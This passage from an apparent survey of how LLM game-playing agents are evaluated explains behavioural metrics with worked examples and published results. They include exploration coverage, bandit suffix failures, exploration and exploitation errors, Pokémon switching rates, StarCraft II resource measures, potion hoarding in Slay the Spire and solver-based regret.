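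Unexpectedly, agents reversed their previous move more often in won runs (18.1% of steps) than in lost runs (15.1%), which Li and colleagues read as a sign that successful agents back out of failed plans. A simpler explanation may be that an agent stuck against a wall isn't moving, so it has nothing to reverse. Counting only the steps on which the agent moved gives reversal rates of roughly 34% in won runs and 40% in lost runs, so the rate is then higher in lost runs. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the denominator. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest reversal rate, 74.5%, on a level of RealSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that it almost never solved.

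### How much the agent has tried

A step can change the grid and still lead back to a room that the agent has already searched five times. Coverage measures deal with this by counting distinct places or options:

exploration coverage = distinct places or options tried / all those available

Coverage divides what the agent has explored, which the action log records, by a total that has to come from elsewhere. *EMemBench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, takes the total from the game itself. In Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, coverage is the share of the 64 × 64 map tiles that the agent has visited, and in text adventures it is the share of the locations listed in the game file. An agent that visits 200 different tiles in Crafter has covered only 4.9% of the map, which may be enough if everything it needs is nearby. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) instead uses a list of checkpoints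 that a competent explorer should find, such as important objects and working mechanisms, and reports the fraction that the agent discovers. This excludes irrelevant areas, but someone has to judge what is relevant.

Coverage also grows with the number of moves. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), agents move around a partly visible image of a handwritten digit. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview covered 57.7% of the image in an average of 3.5 moves under one set-up and 71.7% in 6.2 moves under another, so it covered less new area per move in the second. A *revisit rate*, the share of moves that return to a place already seen, helps distinguish a thorough search from one that is only long.

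*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) measures revisits in more detail, in a game where the player has to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. It records how often an agent returns to a page at all, how often it still reaches the target after doing so, and the largest number of visits to any one page. These measures help distinguish an agent that revisits a page once and then reaches the target from one that keeps returning to the same page.

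Exploration can also be measured over objects and actions. *AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures *object coverage*, the share of object types that the agent has picked up or stored, and *action coverage*, the share of available action types, such as crafting or trading, that it has used. A program generates the text games with new objects, recipes and rules, so that a model can't rely on what it read in training. Each game has a main quest whose stages the agent must complete in order, and a run lasts up to 500 steps. The results below are for two of the six games. The agents differ in whether they keep their full history, keep only the last five steps, look up older events in a database, or update the model's weights during play.

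| Game | Agent | Objects | Actions | Quest stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | GPT-5, full history | 17 of 48 | 14 of 21 | 17 of 17 |
| Mark | GPT-5, last five steps | 16 of 48 | 18 of 21 | 11 of 17 |
| Quarantine | GPT-5, full history | 28 of 79 | 19 of 23 | 13 of 28 |
| Quarantine | GPT-5, last five steps and database | 20 of 79 | 18 of 23 | 4 of 28 |
| Quarantine | GPT-5, last five steps | 15 of 79 | 15 of 23 | 4 of 28 |
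| Quarantine | Qwen3-4B, last five steps and weight updates | 6 of 79 | 21 of 23 | 2 of 28 |

Action coverage is a poor guide to progress in these games. The Qwen agent used more types of action than any other agent in Quarantine but made the least progress. In Mark, the agent that finished the quest used fewer types of action than the one that didn't, partly because it needed only 192 steps. Object coverage matches progress better, but collecting a useless object raises it as much as collecting the one ingredient the quest requires. Two of the GPT-5 agents in Quarantine completed the same four stages, one with 15 objects and the other with 20.

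Zhang and colleagues therefore also test what the agent has learned. Before and after play, the agent takes a multiple-choice quiz on recipes, where objects occur, and how areas connect. In the game Remnant, GPT-5 with its full history improved from 36.5% to 71.3%. GPT-5 without any memory went from 33.9% to 32.2%, as expected if the quiz measures knowledge gained in play and retained. Quizzes every 100 steps showed that the full-history agent learned until about step 300 and then levelled off, when it had largely stopped exploring.

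An agent can also progress further in a game without knowing more about it. In Mark, Qwen3-4B with weight updates and a five-step memory completed seven of the 17 stages, but its quiz score fell from 9.1% to 3.6%. The same model with a database completed only one stage, but its score rose to 33.6%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the weight updates damaged the model's general language ability. A low quiz score doesn't always indicate a lack of knowledge, though. Qwen3-4B with its full history scored zero afterwards, which is worse than guessing, so it was probably failing to give usable answers.

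### Runs that never return to the best option

High coverage helps an agent only if it acts on what it finds. The *multi-armed bandit* is a standard model of the trade-off between looking for something better (*exploration*) and using the best thing found so far (*exploitation*). In this model, an agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each of which gives a reward with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know.

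Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave this problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main version one button paid out 60% of the time and the other four 40%, and a run lasted 100 rounds. With only ten or twenty runs per set-up, the total payout was too noisy to separate good players from bad ones. The researchers counted *suffix failures* instead, which are runs that never choose the best button again after a certain point:

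suffix failure frequency = runs without the best button in the second half / all runs

GPT-4 with a basic prompt had a suffix failure in five of its ten runs, but its median reward was higher than that of *Thompson sampling*, a standard algorithm that picks each button in proportion to the chance that it is the best. On a scale where always pressing a bad button scores about 0 and always pressing the best one scores about 1, GPT-4 scored 0.63 and Thompson sampling 0.47. GPT-4 tended to settle on a button early, and in some runs it was the right one, while Thompson sampling was still losing reward by trying other buttons. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the game to 500 rounds, more than 60% of GPT-4's runs had suffix failures and its reward fell well below Thompson sampling's. The suffix failures in the shorter game had revealed a weakness that the median reward hid.

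An agent can also fail by never settling on one button. To detect this, the study multiplied the share of presses that went to the least-used button by the number of buttons, so an agent that presses every button equally often scores 1. One GPT-4 set-up had no suffix failures, but it scored 0.41 on this measure, compared with 0.28 for Thompson sampling, and its median reward was only 0.33.

Only one set-up avoided both failures. It used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a summary of how often each button had been pressed and its average reward. In a longer test, suffix failures rose from about one run in 40 to about five in 40 when the raw history replaced the summary. The increase could be chance, but it fits the idea that the model had trouble keeping count.

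Those models are now obsolete, but later work has found related failures. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately. Reasoning models were the most promising at exploitation, but every model tested did worse than a simple linear regression. Models helped more with exploration when the options had meaningful descriptions, because the models could then suggest sensible candidates. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that training models on bandit problems reduced their losses relative to the best button but made suffix failures more frequent.

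*Failing to Explore* (2026) reported that simple explore-then-exploit programs beat language models on several search tasks. The models often settled near the first good solution they found. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents could delegate work to one of two partners over 50 rounds. Most committed to a partner within the first few rounds, and in many runs they chose the worse one. *DORA Explorer* (2026) still uses the suffix failure frequency to test methods of improving exploration.

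Besides committing too early, recent models can re-test too much. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory in which an agent has a fixed number of noisy measurements and can use each to test a new candidate or re-test a promising one. Three of five models spent most of their budget on re-testing, while another trusted single readings too much on one of the test problems. A shortage of ideas seems to have been part of the cause of the re-testing, although it looks like excessive caution in a log, because the models re-tested less when the researchers gave them a list of untried candidates.

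Suffix failures are hard to measure in most games because the experimenter has to know the best option. In a bandit task the experimenter knows it because they set the payouts, but nobody knows the best deck for a given run of *Slay the Spire*.

### Exploration and exploitation errors

Bandit tasks also don't involve movement, since the agent can press any button at any time. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) devised a measure for agents that must move to reach their goals. It doesn't require a single correct strategy.

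The agent moves through a grid and learns what a cell contains only by entering it. Some cells hold tasks, and the agent can complete a task only after completing certain others. It has to find out which ones as it goes. The run succeeds if the agent completes a final goal task within a limit of three moves per walkable cell. The tasks have random names such as D7UX, so general knowledge doesn't help.

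A task is *ready* when the agent has found it and completed its prerequisites. At each step the software works out which destinations would be useful:

| Situation | Useful destinations | A wasted step counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Unvisited cells next to visited ones | Exploration error |
| The goal is ready | The goal | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready and no unvisited cells remain | Those tasks | Exploitation error |
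| Other tasks are ready and unvisited cells remain | Both | Both errors |

A step that enters a new cell or completes a task is never an error. Any other step is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. When there are several destinations, a step towards one of them is harder to judge, because an agent in a corridor with unexplored cells at both ends could pace up and down forever and every step would take it nearer to one end.

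To catch such pacing, Park and colleagues compute a *stale score* from the agent's path since it last made progress:

stale score = closed loops + excess crossings + excess visits

The number of closed loops is the number of different connections between cells that the agent has used, minus the number of different cells it has visited, plus one. Excess crossings are crossings of the same connection after the second, and excess visits are visits to the same cell after the second. Two crossings or visits are allowed because an agent must be able to enter a dead end and come back out. If there are several useful destinations, a step towards one of them is an error only if it raises the stale score.

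In this example, cells A, B and C lie in a row, all already explored, with useful destinations elsewhere on both sides. The agent walks A, B, C, B, A, going up a branch and back, and the stale score is still 0. If it now steps to B again, the score rises to 2, because this is the third crossing between A and B and the third visit to B. A further step to C is the third crossing between B and C, which raises the score to 3, and both steps count as errors.

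The last stage is to divide by opportunities:

exploration error = wasted steps while exploration was useful / all steps while it was useful

and likewise for exploitation. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps with no task ready and wastes five, takes ten with both choices open and wastes two, and takes ten with the goal ready and wastes one. Its exploration error is (5 + 2)/30, or 0.23, and its exploitation error is (2 + 1)/20, or 0.15. The two steps wasted while both choices were open count in both figures, because the log cannot show what the agent was trying to do.

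Park and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They fitted straight lines to predict the models' success rates from the logarithm of each type of error. Exploration error accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success rate (*R*² = 0.947), while exploitation error accounted for 0.6% (*R*² = 0.006).

### Is the result built into the task?

Poor exploration probably accounts for much of task failure, because an agent cannot complete a task that it hasn't found. The limit of 3*N* moves strengthens this link, since wasted exploration steps leave fewer moves for the tasks. An agent that searches systematically and backs out of dead ends can visit all *N* cells in fewer than 2*N* moves, which leaves more than a third of its moves to complete the tasks.

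The design also weakens any link between exploitation error and success. An agent that finds few tasks has few chances to waste steps reaching them, so it can fail with a low exploitation error. In a smaller test on four other maps, GPT-4.1 had an exploitation error of only 0.017 and succeeded in 15% of its runs. Park and colleagues attribute the two results to the structure of the task. A game that gave the agent the map and made the order of tasks difficult might well show the opposite pattern.

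There are also only 13 data points, one per model, and models that explore well are likely to be better at other things too. But when the researchers tried four prompts on a single model, GPT-4.1, the prompt that told it to prioritize unvisited cells produced the lowest exploration error and the highest success rate. This is evidence that better exploration improves success in this task.

Exploration error and success rate are closely related across models, but in the smaller test they did not always move together within a single model. When Park and colleagues replaced the random task names with cooking terms such as "Tomato Pasta", Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's exploration error rose from 0.181 to 0.241 while its success rate stayed at 25%. GPT-4.1's error fell, and its success rate rose from 15% to 45%.

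The metric is still useful as a description of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded in every run, but their logs differ in the second half of a run. Claude tended to go straight to tasks it already knew about, while Gemini kept entering new cells along the way. Neither habit is an error in this task, although entering new cells might be one in a game where unknown rooms contain enemies.

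### One number, several possible faults

A poor score on any of these measures can have several causes, as the switches in the invented Pokémon battle could. For example, an agent that walks into a wall twenty times has a low meaningful step ratio, but it could have done so for different reasons.

An agent that wastes moves may have misread the map. Li and colleagues saw models confuse rows with columns and treat distant objects as adjacent. The agent may also have read the map correctly but planned badly, like the agents that kept walking into a wall between them and a key. The perception-action interface may also be at fault. In some of these games, the first press of a direction only turns the character, and the model has to repeat it to move. If the text map doesn't show which way the character is facing, the first press changes nothing visible and counts as wasted, even though it was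 necessary. The harness can also cause repetition. In the basic setting, the prompt leaves out the previous action, so a model that has just hit a wall receives almost the same text again, with little in it to prompt a different answer.

Waiting is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues' harness replaces any answer it cannot parse with "wait". Two of their agents never produced a valid action, so their recorded experience consists entirely of waiting, and a reader who saw only the actions might take them for extremely cautious players.

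Changing one part of the agent narrows down the possible causes of a failure. In *MNIST-PRO*, Gemini-3.6-Flash revisited places on 16.3% of its moves when it kept track of its position in text and 6.1% when it had a grid map, so the format of its notes caused many of the repeats. But GPT-5.6-Terra, which also had a grid map, still revisited places on 46.1% of its moves at a harder level, so those repeats must have another cause. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a running summary of visited cells, unvisited neighbours and ready tasks, all of which the model could have worked out from its own history. Exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053, exploitation error fell from 0.160 to 0.044, and success rose from 63.0% to 92.6%. Much of the measured exploration error apparently came from trouble keeping track of the past.

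*Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (2026) adds a second record to the action log by having agents write down a map as they search a set of rooms. The benchmark measures the share of rooms covered and the share of movement commands that succeed, since failed movements use up steps that the agent could have spent exploring. It scores the map only against objects that the agent saw, so that poor exploration doesn't also lower the map score. When an object that the agent saw is missing from the final map, earlier versions help to show whether the agent recorded it and then lost track of it, or never wrote it down.

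## Measures of switching, resources and inventory use

An agent can explore a game thoroughly and still lose because it uses its turns, money or items badly. Action logs also record these uses, so they are easy to count. The counts are harder to interpret than counts of steps into walls, because switching, saving money or keeping a potion is often the right choice.

### What a switch costs

A switch in a Pokémon battle uses up the turn and exposes the incoming creature to attack, but it can still pay off.

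Suppose the active creature can take off 25% of the opponent's hit points each turn while losing 60% of its own, and a creature in reserve would take off 50% and lose 15%. If the agent stays in, its creature faints on the second turn, having done at most half the damage needed. If the agent switches, it does no damage on the first turn, but the new creature wins on the third and loses at most 45% of its hit points, so the switch is worth the lost turn. Switching again right away would give up a second turn, which the opponent could use to strengthen its creature.

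The basic measure is

switching rate = chosen switches / turns on which the agent chose an action

A stricter version of the switch rate counts only the turns on which the agent had another creature to switch to. An agent that switches four times in 20 turns has a switch rate of 20%, but if it is down to its last creature for five of those turns, the stricter rate is four out of 15, or 27%.

A second measure counts how often one switch follows another:

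consecutive-switch rate = chosen switches made the turn after a switch / all chosen switches

In the invented battle at the start, Agent A chose to switch on three of the last four turns, a switching rate of 75%. Two of those three switches immediately followed another switch, so its consecutive-switch rate is 67%.

### Panic switching in PokéLLMon

PokéLLMon, the agent that Hu and colleagues built on GPT-4 in early 2024, is the standard example of these measures in use. The harness already gave the model feedback on the previous turn and facts about types and moves, which had raised its win rate against a rule-based bot from 26% to 58%. Human players beat the same bot 60% of the time. The researchers then compared four ways of getting an answer from the model, with 100 battles for each:

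| Method | Win rate | Switching rate | Switched on the previous turn | Switched on either of the previous two turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58% | 17.05% | 6.21% | 22.98% |
| Chain-of-thought | 54% | 26.15% | 10.77% | 34.23% |
| Vote among three answers | 64% | 16.00% | 1.99% | 19.86% |
| Model picks the best of its own three options | 60% | 19.70% | 5.88% | 23.08% |

The last two columns are shares of all chosen switches.

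The win rates alone are weak evidence of a difference between the methods. If two equally good agents played 100 battles each, their win rates would differ by ten points or more about one time in seven, so even the gap between chain-of-thought and voting could be luck. The switching rates come from about 1,900 turns per method, and the rise from 17% to 26% is much too large to be chance.

Hu and colleagues then read what the model had written before it switched. In one case, it wrote that the opposing Drapion had doubled its attack and would probably knock out the agent's slower Doublade in one hit, so it switched. That decision is reasonable by itself, and the fault shows only over several turns, when the agent repeats the same kind of argument about the creature it has just brought in. In one battle, it switched three times in a row while the opponent raised its attack to four times the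 normal level. The opponent then defeated the whole team.

The fix was to replace the written reasoning with a vote, which suppresses choices the model makes only occasionally. If each answer has a 10% chance of being a particular switch, that switch wins a majority of three answers only 2.8% of the time. Compared with direct answers, voting hardly changed the overall switching rate but cut back-to-back switches from roughly 20 per 100 battles to 6.

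The same table also weakens the panic explanation. If an agent decided whether to switch independently of the previous turn, its consecutive-switch rate would equal its switching rate. With chain-of-thought that would be 26%, but the actual rate was 10.8%, so even this agent usually avoided switching twice in a row. More switching overall would also produce more consecutive switches, which accounts for about three quarters of the rise in the consecutive-switch rate from 6.2% to 10.8%. Chain-of-thought mainly made the agent switch more often overall.

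Voting didn't reduce another pattern that may be a fault, in which the agent switches, takes one other action, such as an attack, and then switches again. Subtracting one column from the other gives the share of switches that completed this pattern, which was 16.8% for direct answers and 17.9% with voting.

It is also unclear which component was at fault. The prompt included a log of recent turns, so the model could see that it had just switched, though not why. Voting helped without any addition to memory, which suggests that unstable reasoning was at least part of the cause. Missing knowledge can also raise the switching rate, because an agent that doesn't know its other options will switch more often. Once the harness supplied descriptions of moves, the agent responded to a dangerous ground attack by using Magnet Rise, which made its creature immune, instead of switching as it usually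 would have.

A switching rate would not reveal some of PokéLLMon's losses, because an agent that attacks every turn has a perfect-looking rate of zero even when its attacks cannot win the battle. In 16 of PokéLLMon's 105 ladder battles, the human opponent played for attrition, using sturdy creatures that kept healing themselves. The agent won three of these and 48 of the other 89. The healing move restores half of a creature's hit points, so attacks that do less damage than that each turn never defeat it. A player can overcome this by first spending several turns building up attack strength, and Hu and colleagues attribute the agent's failure to the lack of a plan that lasts across turns.

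### The PokéAgent battle track

The competition that Karten and colleagues ran in 2025, and turned into a permanent benchmark in 2026, has far more data. Its main measures are a Bradley–Terry rating, Glicko-1, GXE, Elo and the raw win rate, all outcome measures computed from who won. Over 1.6 million matches, the first four agreed on the top three agents. From fourth place down, Elo and Bradley–Terry often disagreed, so the choice of measure can change an agent's rank.

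For language models there are also a few figures that describe play. The rows below are five of 14 models on a ladder with nearly unlimited thinking time:

| Model | Rank by GXE | Output tokens per turn | Turns per battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 54 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4,270 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 137 | 24.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10 | 6,218 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 14 | 8 | 22.9 |

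(A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one.)

Neither output nor battle length tracks playing strength. The two best models differ in output by a factor of about 80, and GPT-5.2 and MiniMax play battles of similar length with very different results. A short battle can be a quick win or a quick defeat, so battle length would be more informative if reported separately for wins and defeats. None of these figures shows what the agents did with their turns.

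Karten and colleagues report "panic behavior" among weaker models, a broader term than Hu's panic switching. After a small tactical error, the models made further errors and lost battles that they could still have won. The researchers also saw Qwen models get stuck re-checking simple type match-ups while the battle went on. A token count might help detect this, but long reasoning can also accompany strong play, as it did for GPT-5.2.

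Switching rates computed from the competition's own ladder would also be hard to interpret. Many language-model agents ran low on time there and fell back on a simpler method of choosing actions. Their logs therefore mix actions from both methods, and a high switching rate could come from either. To separate them, the log would have to mark which method chose each action.

### When frequent switching is correct

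Good players sometimes switch often. *PokéChamp* describes an agent that reached expert level against people on the ladder in September 2024 but struggled against opponents who switched excessively or stalled. Frequent switching evidently worked for some of those opponents.

Bluffing is one reason to exclude forced replacements from counts of consecutive switches. In one of PokéLLMon's battles, the agent had a single chance to use a strengthened attack. Its opponent replaced a fainted creature with Kyurem, which is weak to dragon attacks, so the agent chose a dragon attack. On that same turn, the opponent switched to Tapu Bulu, which is immune to them. A log that counted forced replacements would record two switches in a row and might flag a successful bluff as a fault.

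A second switch can also be correct if the opponent has switched, because the match-up that justified the first one no longer exists. A narrower measure would count consecutive switches only when the opponent kept the same creature on the field throughout. It can be computed from ordinary battle logs. It would still flag some good play, such as bringing in one creature to absorb an attack and then a second one to strike back, so an agent's count should be compared with a reference player's. Hu's comparison has no row for humans. The four million player-view records that Karten and colleagues rebuilt from human battles could provide a human baseline, broken down by rating and by the state of the battle.

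Switching rates can also depend on the harness. In *Large Language Models as Pokémon Battle Agents*, the prompt includes advice to switch out of a bad position without hesitation, and a statement that replacing a creature with less than 25% of its hit points is nearly always best. A model that switches often under that prompt may just be following instructions. Switching rates from different harnesses are comparable only if the prompts give similar advice.

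### Money and supply in StarCraft II

Strategy games add an economy. In StarCraft II, a real-time game, players gather minerals and gas and spend them on buildings, units and upgrades. Every unit takes up some *supply*, also called population. Certain buildings raise the supply cap, up to a maximum of 200. A player at the cap can't train more units until there is room.

Ma, Mi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, converted the game into text. Their environment, TextStarCraft II, lets a model decide what to build, train and research, while scripts place the buildings and aim the attacks. They scored the model's management with four measures:

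| Measure | Formula | Bad value | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population block ratio | time at the population cap / length of the game | High | The agent built capacity too late and had to stop training units |
| Resource utilisation ratio | total minerals and gas spent before first reaching maximum supply | High | The agent paid a lot for its growth |
| Average population utilisation | average of (population used / population cap) over all steps until full supply | Low | The agent paid for capacity and left it empty |
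| Technology rate | technologies completed / technologies available | Low | The agent neglected upgrades |

The wording for resource utilisation follows *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025). Despite its name, the metric is an amount, not a ratio.

Suppose an agent's population at four equally spaced moments is 12 of 15, 15 of 15, 15 of 23 and 21 of 23. Its average utilisation is (0.80 + 1 + 0.65 + 0.91)/4, or 84%. It was at the cap at one of the four moments, so its block ratio is 25%. Both values are high, which is good for utilisation but bad for the block ratio. An agent that fills more of its capacity will reach the cap more often, so improving utilisation tends to worsen the block ratio.

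The same conflict appears in the 2023 results. Each model played 20 games against the game's built-in AI at level 5:

| Model | Games won | Block ratio | Resources spent | Population utilisation | Technology rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12 | 3.4% | 8,306 | 71.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11 | 7.8% | 7,875 | 76.1% | 44.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 5 | 3.2% | 9,284 | 66.1% | 35.7% |
| GLM-4 | 4 | 3.3% | 3,131 | 66.4% | 29.0% |
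| Claude 2.1 | 3 | 2.2% | 10,867 | 66.0% | 43.1% |

GPT-3.5 had the highest block ratio and won 11 games, while Claude 2.1 had the lowest and won three. Including four smaller models that Ma and colleagues trained on GPT-3.5's games, the correlation between block ratio and wins is about +0.3, so models that were blocked more tended to win slightly more. The correlation between population utilisation and wins is about +0.9. With nine models and 20 games each, these figures are rough, but they don't support treating a low block ratio as a sign of skill.

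A weak economy is the likely explanation. An agent that can't afford many units will rarely run out of room for them. The remedy is to count only the time when being blocked made a difference:

adjusted block ratio = time at the cap with enough money for another unit / all time with enough money for another unit

Time at the maximum supply of 200 should be left out of the block ratio, because no building can raise the cap further. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* defines the ratio as the share of time spent at exactly 200, which only an agent with a large army can reach. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) instead counts any time when a full cap prevents production. A high value therefore means unspent resources under the first definition and poor planning under the second.

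Resource utilisation is also hard to interpret. Lower spending is supposed to be better, but GLM-4 spent the least by far and won only four games. One possible reason is that it often lost before it had spent much. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* uses the same name for the average amount spent per time step, where higher is better. Copying a "resource utilisation ratio" from one paper into another's table could therefore reverse its meaning. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) still uses the original measures to score a newer agent.

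A low technology rate can reflect a choice of strategy. The smaller trained models mostly built large numbers of one unit, the stalker. One of them, with 1.8 billion parameters, completed only 21% of technologies but won eight games, more than twice as many as Claude 2.1, which completed 43%.

The best evidence for any of these measures comes from a training experiment. Ma and colleagues sorted the games that GPT-3.5 had won by population utilisation and trained a separate model on each quarter. The model trained on the top quarter won 54 of 100 games, while those trained on the second, third and bottom quarters won 39, 37 and 29. Since every training game was a win, population utilisation provided information beyond the result. This doesn't prove that filling population capacity causes wins, because the games with high utilisation may have been better played in other ways. A model trained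 on all the wins won 48 of 100 games, close enough to 54 that luck could explain the difference.

### Separating the model from its interface

*DSGBench* (2025), a benchmark of several strategy games, uses simpler economic measures for StarCraft II:

resources per minute = resources collected / minutes played

efficiency of resource use = resources spent / resources collected × 100%

supply usage rate = current supply used / current supply cap × 100%

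technology completion rate = technologies researched / relevant technologies

Low values are bad for all four measures. Few resources collected per minute suggest a weak economy, and a low efficiency of resource use means that resources went unspent. An agent that collects 5,000 and spends 4,500 has an efficiency of 90%. It would score the same if it had spent the 4,500 on useless buildings, so the measure detects hoarding but not waste. The supply usage rate is a snapshot, so its value depends on when it is measured.

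*Grounding accuracy* measures how precisely and how often the agent's intended actions turn into actions in the game. Reading it together with the economic measures helps to locate a fault. If money piles up and grounding accuracy is low, the model may have ordered units that the interface never delivered. If accuracy is high, the unspent money probably means that the model didn't order enough, which suggests a problem in its reasoning or memory.

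The benchmark also combines game measures into scores for general capabilities, such as strategic planning, and tracks the agent's decisions during play. The capability scores allow comparison between games that have no measures in common, but they are less directly tied to the game log. A low planning score could mean that the agent saved too much, researched too little or kept hitting the supply cap, and finding out which requires going back to the individual measures. The tracked decisions are more useful for finding the cause because they preserve the order of events.

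Resource use is worth measuring over time because good spending changes during a game. *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) describes the first agent to defeat TextStarCraft II's Elite opponent, and plots its resources over time. At the next difficulty level down, the agent had collected 20% more minerals than the earlier agent after five minutes and 40% more gas after eight. It concentrated on minerals for the first eight minutes, then turned to gas to build its later army. An average over the whole game would hide this shift and could make it seem that the agent neglected gas.

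### Accounting for items

Items are harder to judge than money because most of them work once and only in certain situations. It helps to begin with a complete account. Every item an agent collects ends in one of four ways:

items collected = used to good effect + used to no effect + thrown away or sold + still held at the end

Dividing each term by the number collected gives four shares that add up to 100%. The first and last are the most informative. An item the agent still holds when it loses did not help it, unless the item had a permanent effect.

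A raw usage rate, the usual shortcut, can be badly misleading. In this invented example, two agents each lose ten runs of *Slay the Spire*. A turn counts as dangerous if the enemies have announced an attack that would take at least a quarter of the player's remaining hit points.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Combat turns | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Potions collected | 40 | 20 |
| Potions drunk | 24 | 18 |
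| Potions held at death | 16 | 2 |
| Turns with a potion in hand | 800 | 150 |
| Dangerous turns with a potion in hand | 120 | 40 |
| Potions drunk on dangerous turns | 12 | 16 |

Agent A drinks a potion on 2.4% of its combat turns and Agent B on 1.8%, so Agent A seems to use potions more freely. But Agent B had no potion on 850 of its turns. Dividing by the turns on which drinking was possible gives

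Agent A: 24/800 = 3%

Agent B: 18/150 = 12%

and the order is reversed. Agent B is four times as ready to drink a potion when it has one. On dangerous turns the figures are 12/120, or 10%, and 16/40, or 40%. Agent A also died with 40% of its potions unused, compared with 10% for Agent B.

Hoarding also increases the corrected rate's denominator, the number of turns on which an agent holds a potion, so the rate falls when an agent saves potions, even if saving them is right. The inverse may be clearer. For every potion it drank, Agent A spent 33 turns holding one, and Agent B spent about eight. Whether eight turns is better than 33 depends on what happened during them, so the figure for dangerous turns is worth the extra work.

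### Caution and late losses in SpireBench

Over-cautious play is a reported finding of SpireBench, which Lowe and Keemink published in October 2026. They tested 20 language models on the complete original Slay the Spire at Ascension 20. Chen and colleagues summarise the result as frontier models matching the average human player but staying far behind experts. Fujiwara (2026) lists GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 among the models in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, a report for the Japanese games site Automaton. The report's headline finding is that the models struggle badly in the second half of a run and die because they put safety first.

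These could be two signs of one failure, because safe choices early in a run often make the agent weaker later. An agent that always heals at rest sites instead of upgrading cards reaches the last fights with a weak deck. An agent that avoids elites, which are optional fights against strong enemies, misses the relics they provide. Chen and colleagues similarly say that adding many cards helps an agent survive in the short term but often harms the run as a whole.

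Late losses are weak evidence of caution on their own. The networks of Chen and colleagues play the sequel at expert level, and 47–68% of each character's losses still come in the final two boss fights. Those fights are hard, and an agent that survives everything else has nowhere else to lose. To show that caution is responsible, a tester would need measures of caution taken from the earlier part of the run, each divided by its opportunities:

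unneeded rest rate = rests taken with most hit points left / rest sites visited with most hit points left

elite avoidance = elites avoided when the agent was strong enough to fight them / elites it was strong enough to fight

potions held at death = potions in hand at death / potions collected

If agents with high values die late more often than agents that reached the same floor with low values, caution becomes a much better explanation. The second measure also needs a solver or an expert player to judge what counts as strong enough.

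### When hoarding is correct

Saving an item is right when it will probably be worth more later. Suppose that drinking a potion now would prevent 12 points of damage and drinking it in the next boss fight would prevent 40. If hit points are worth the same in both fights, the agent should save the potion when

chance of reaching the boss × 40 > 12

which means a chance above 30%. At 50% the potion is worth 20 points if saved, and the agent should keep it. At 25% it is worth only 10, and the agent should drink it now.

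The right amount of hoarding therefore depends on how good the agent is. An expert that nearly always reaches the boss should save the potion, but a weak agent that copies this habit will often die with it unused. This may matter for language models, which are trained on a lot of advice written by and for good players. A human expert's usage rate is also a poor target for an agent that survives much less often.

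Saving gold can be right for the same reason. In one run, both of the relics that 8e9f's engine took from bosses turned out badly, and the run recovered only because the engine still had gold to spend at a shop in the third act. A count of unspent gold taken just before that shop would have made the engine look like it was hoarding.

An agent has no reason to save potions during the final boss fight, so losing that fight with a useful potion left is hard to justify, though a few potions would have made no difference. Chen and colleagues built software that can save a player's deck, relics, potions, hit points and gold during a run and start a fresh fight from that state, with new random events. A tester could use it to replay the lost fight a few hundred times with the agent free to act as before, and a few hundred more with the agent instructed to drink the potion on the first dangerous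 turn. If the agent survives no more often in the second set, leaving the potion unused was not the reason it lost.

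## Judging single decisions in won and lost games

In some games, a tester can judge a decision by taking the position from the log and comparing the agent's move with the one a much stronger player would choose. This is more direct than replaying a lost fight hundreds of times, which is a slow way to find out whether one unused potion mattered. The score doesn't depend on the result of the game, so the method works on wins as well as losses.

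### Regret and the optimal-move rate

The best possible reference player is a *solver*, a program that works out the result of every legal move if both sides play perfectly from then on. Its answers supply the values in the definition of *regret*:

regret = value of the best available move − value of the move played

If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, a move that turns a won position into a drawn one has a regret of 0.5. Any move in a lost position has a regret of zero, because no better move was available.

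The *optimal-move rate* ignores how much each error costs:

optimal-move rate = moves with zero regret / all moves

Several moves can be equally good, so fair scoring has to credit all of them. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), a test of chess-trained language models, does this for puzzles. In a mate-in-four puzzle, it counts any move that leaves mate in three as correct.

In this invented game, two players take turns removing one, two or three sticks from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last stick wins. A player who leaves a multiple of four sticks can always win by answering one stick with three, two with two, and three with one.

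| Turn | Player | Sticks left | Takes | Right move | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | 21 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Opponent | 18 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Agent | 17 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Opponent | 15 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Agent | 14 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
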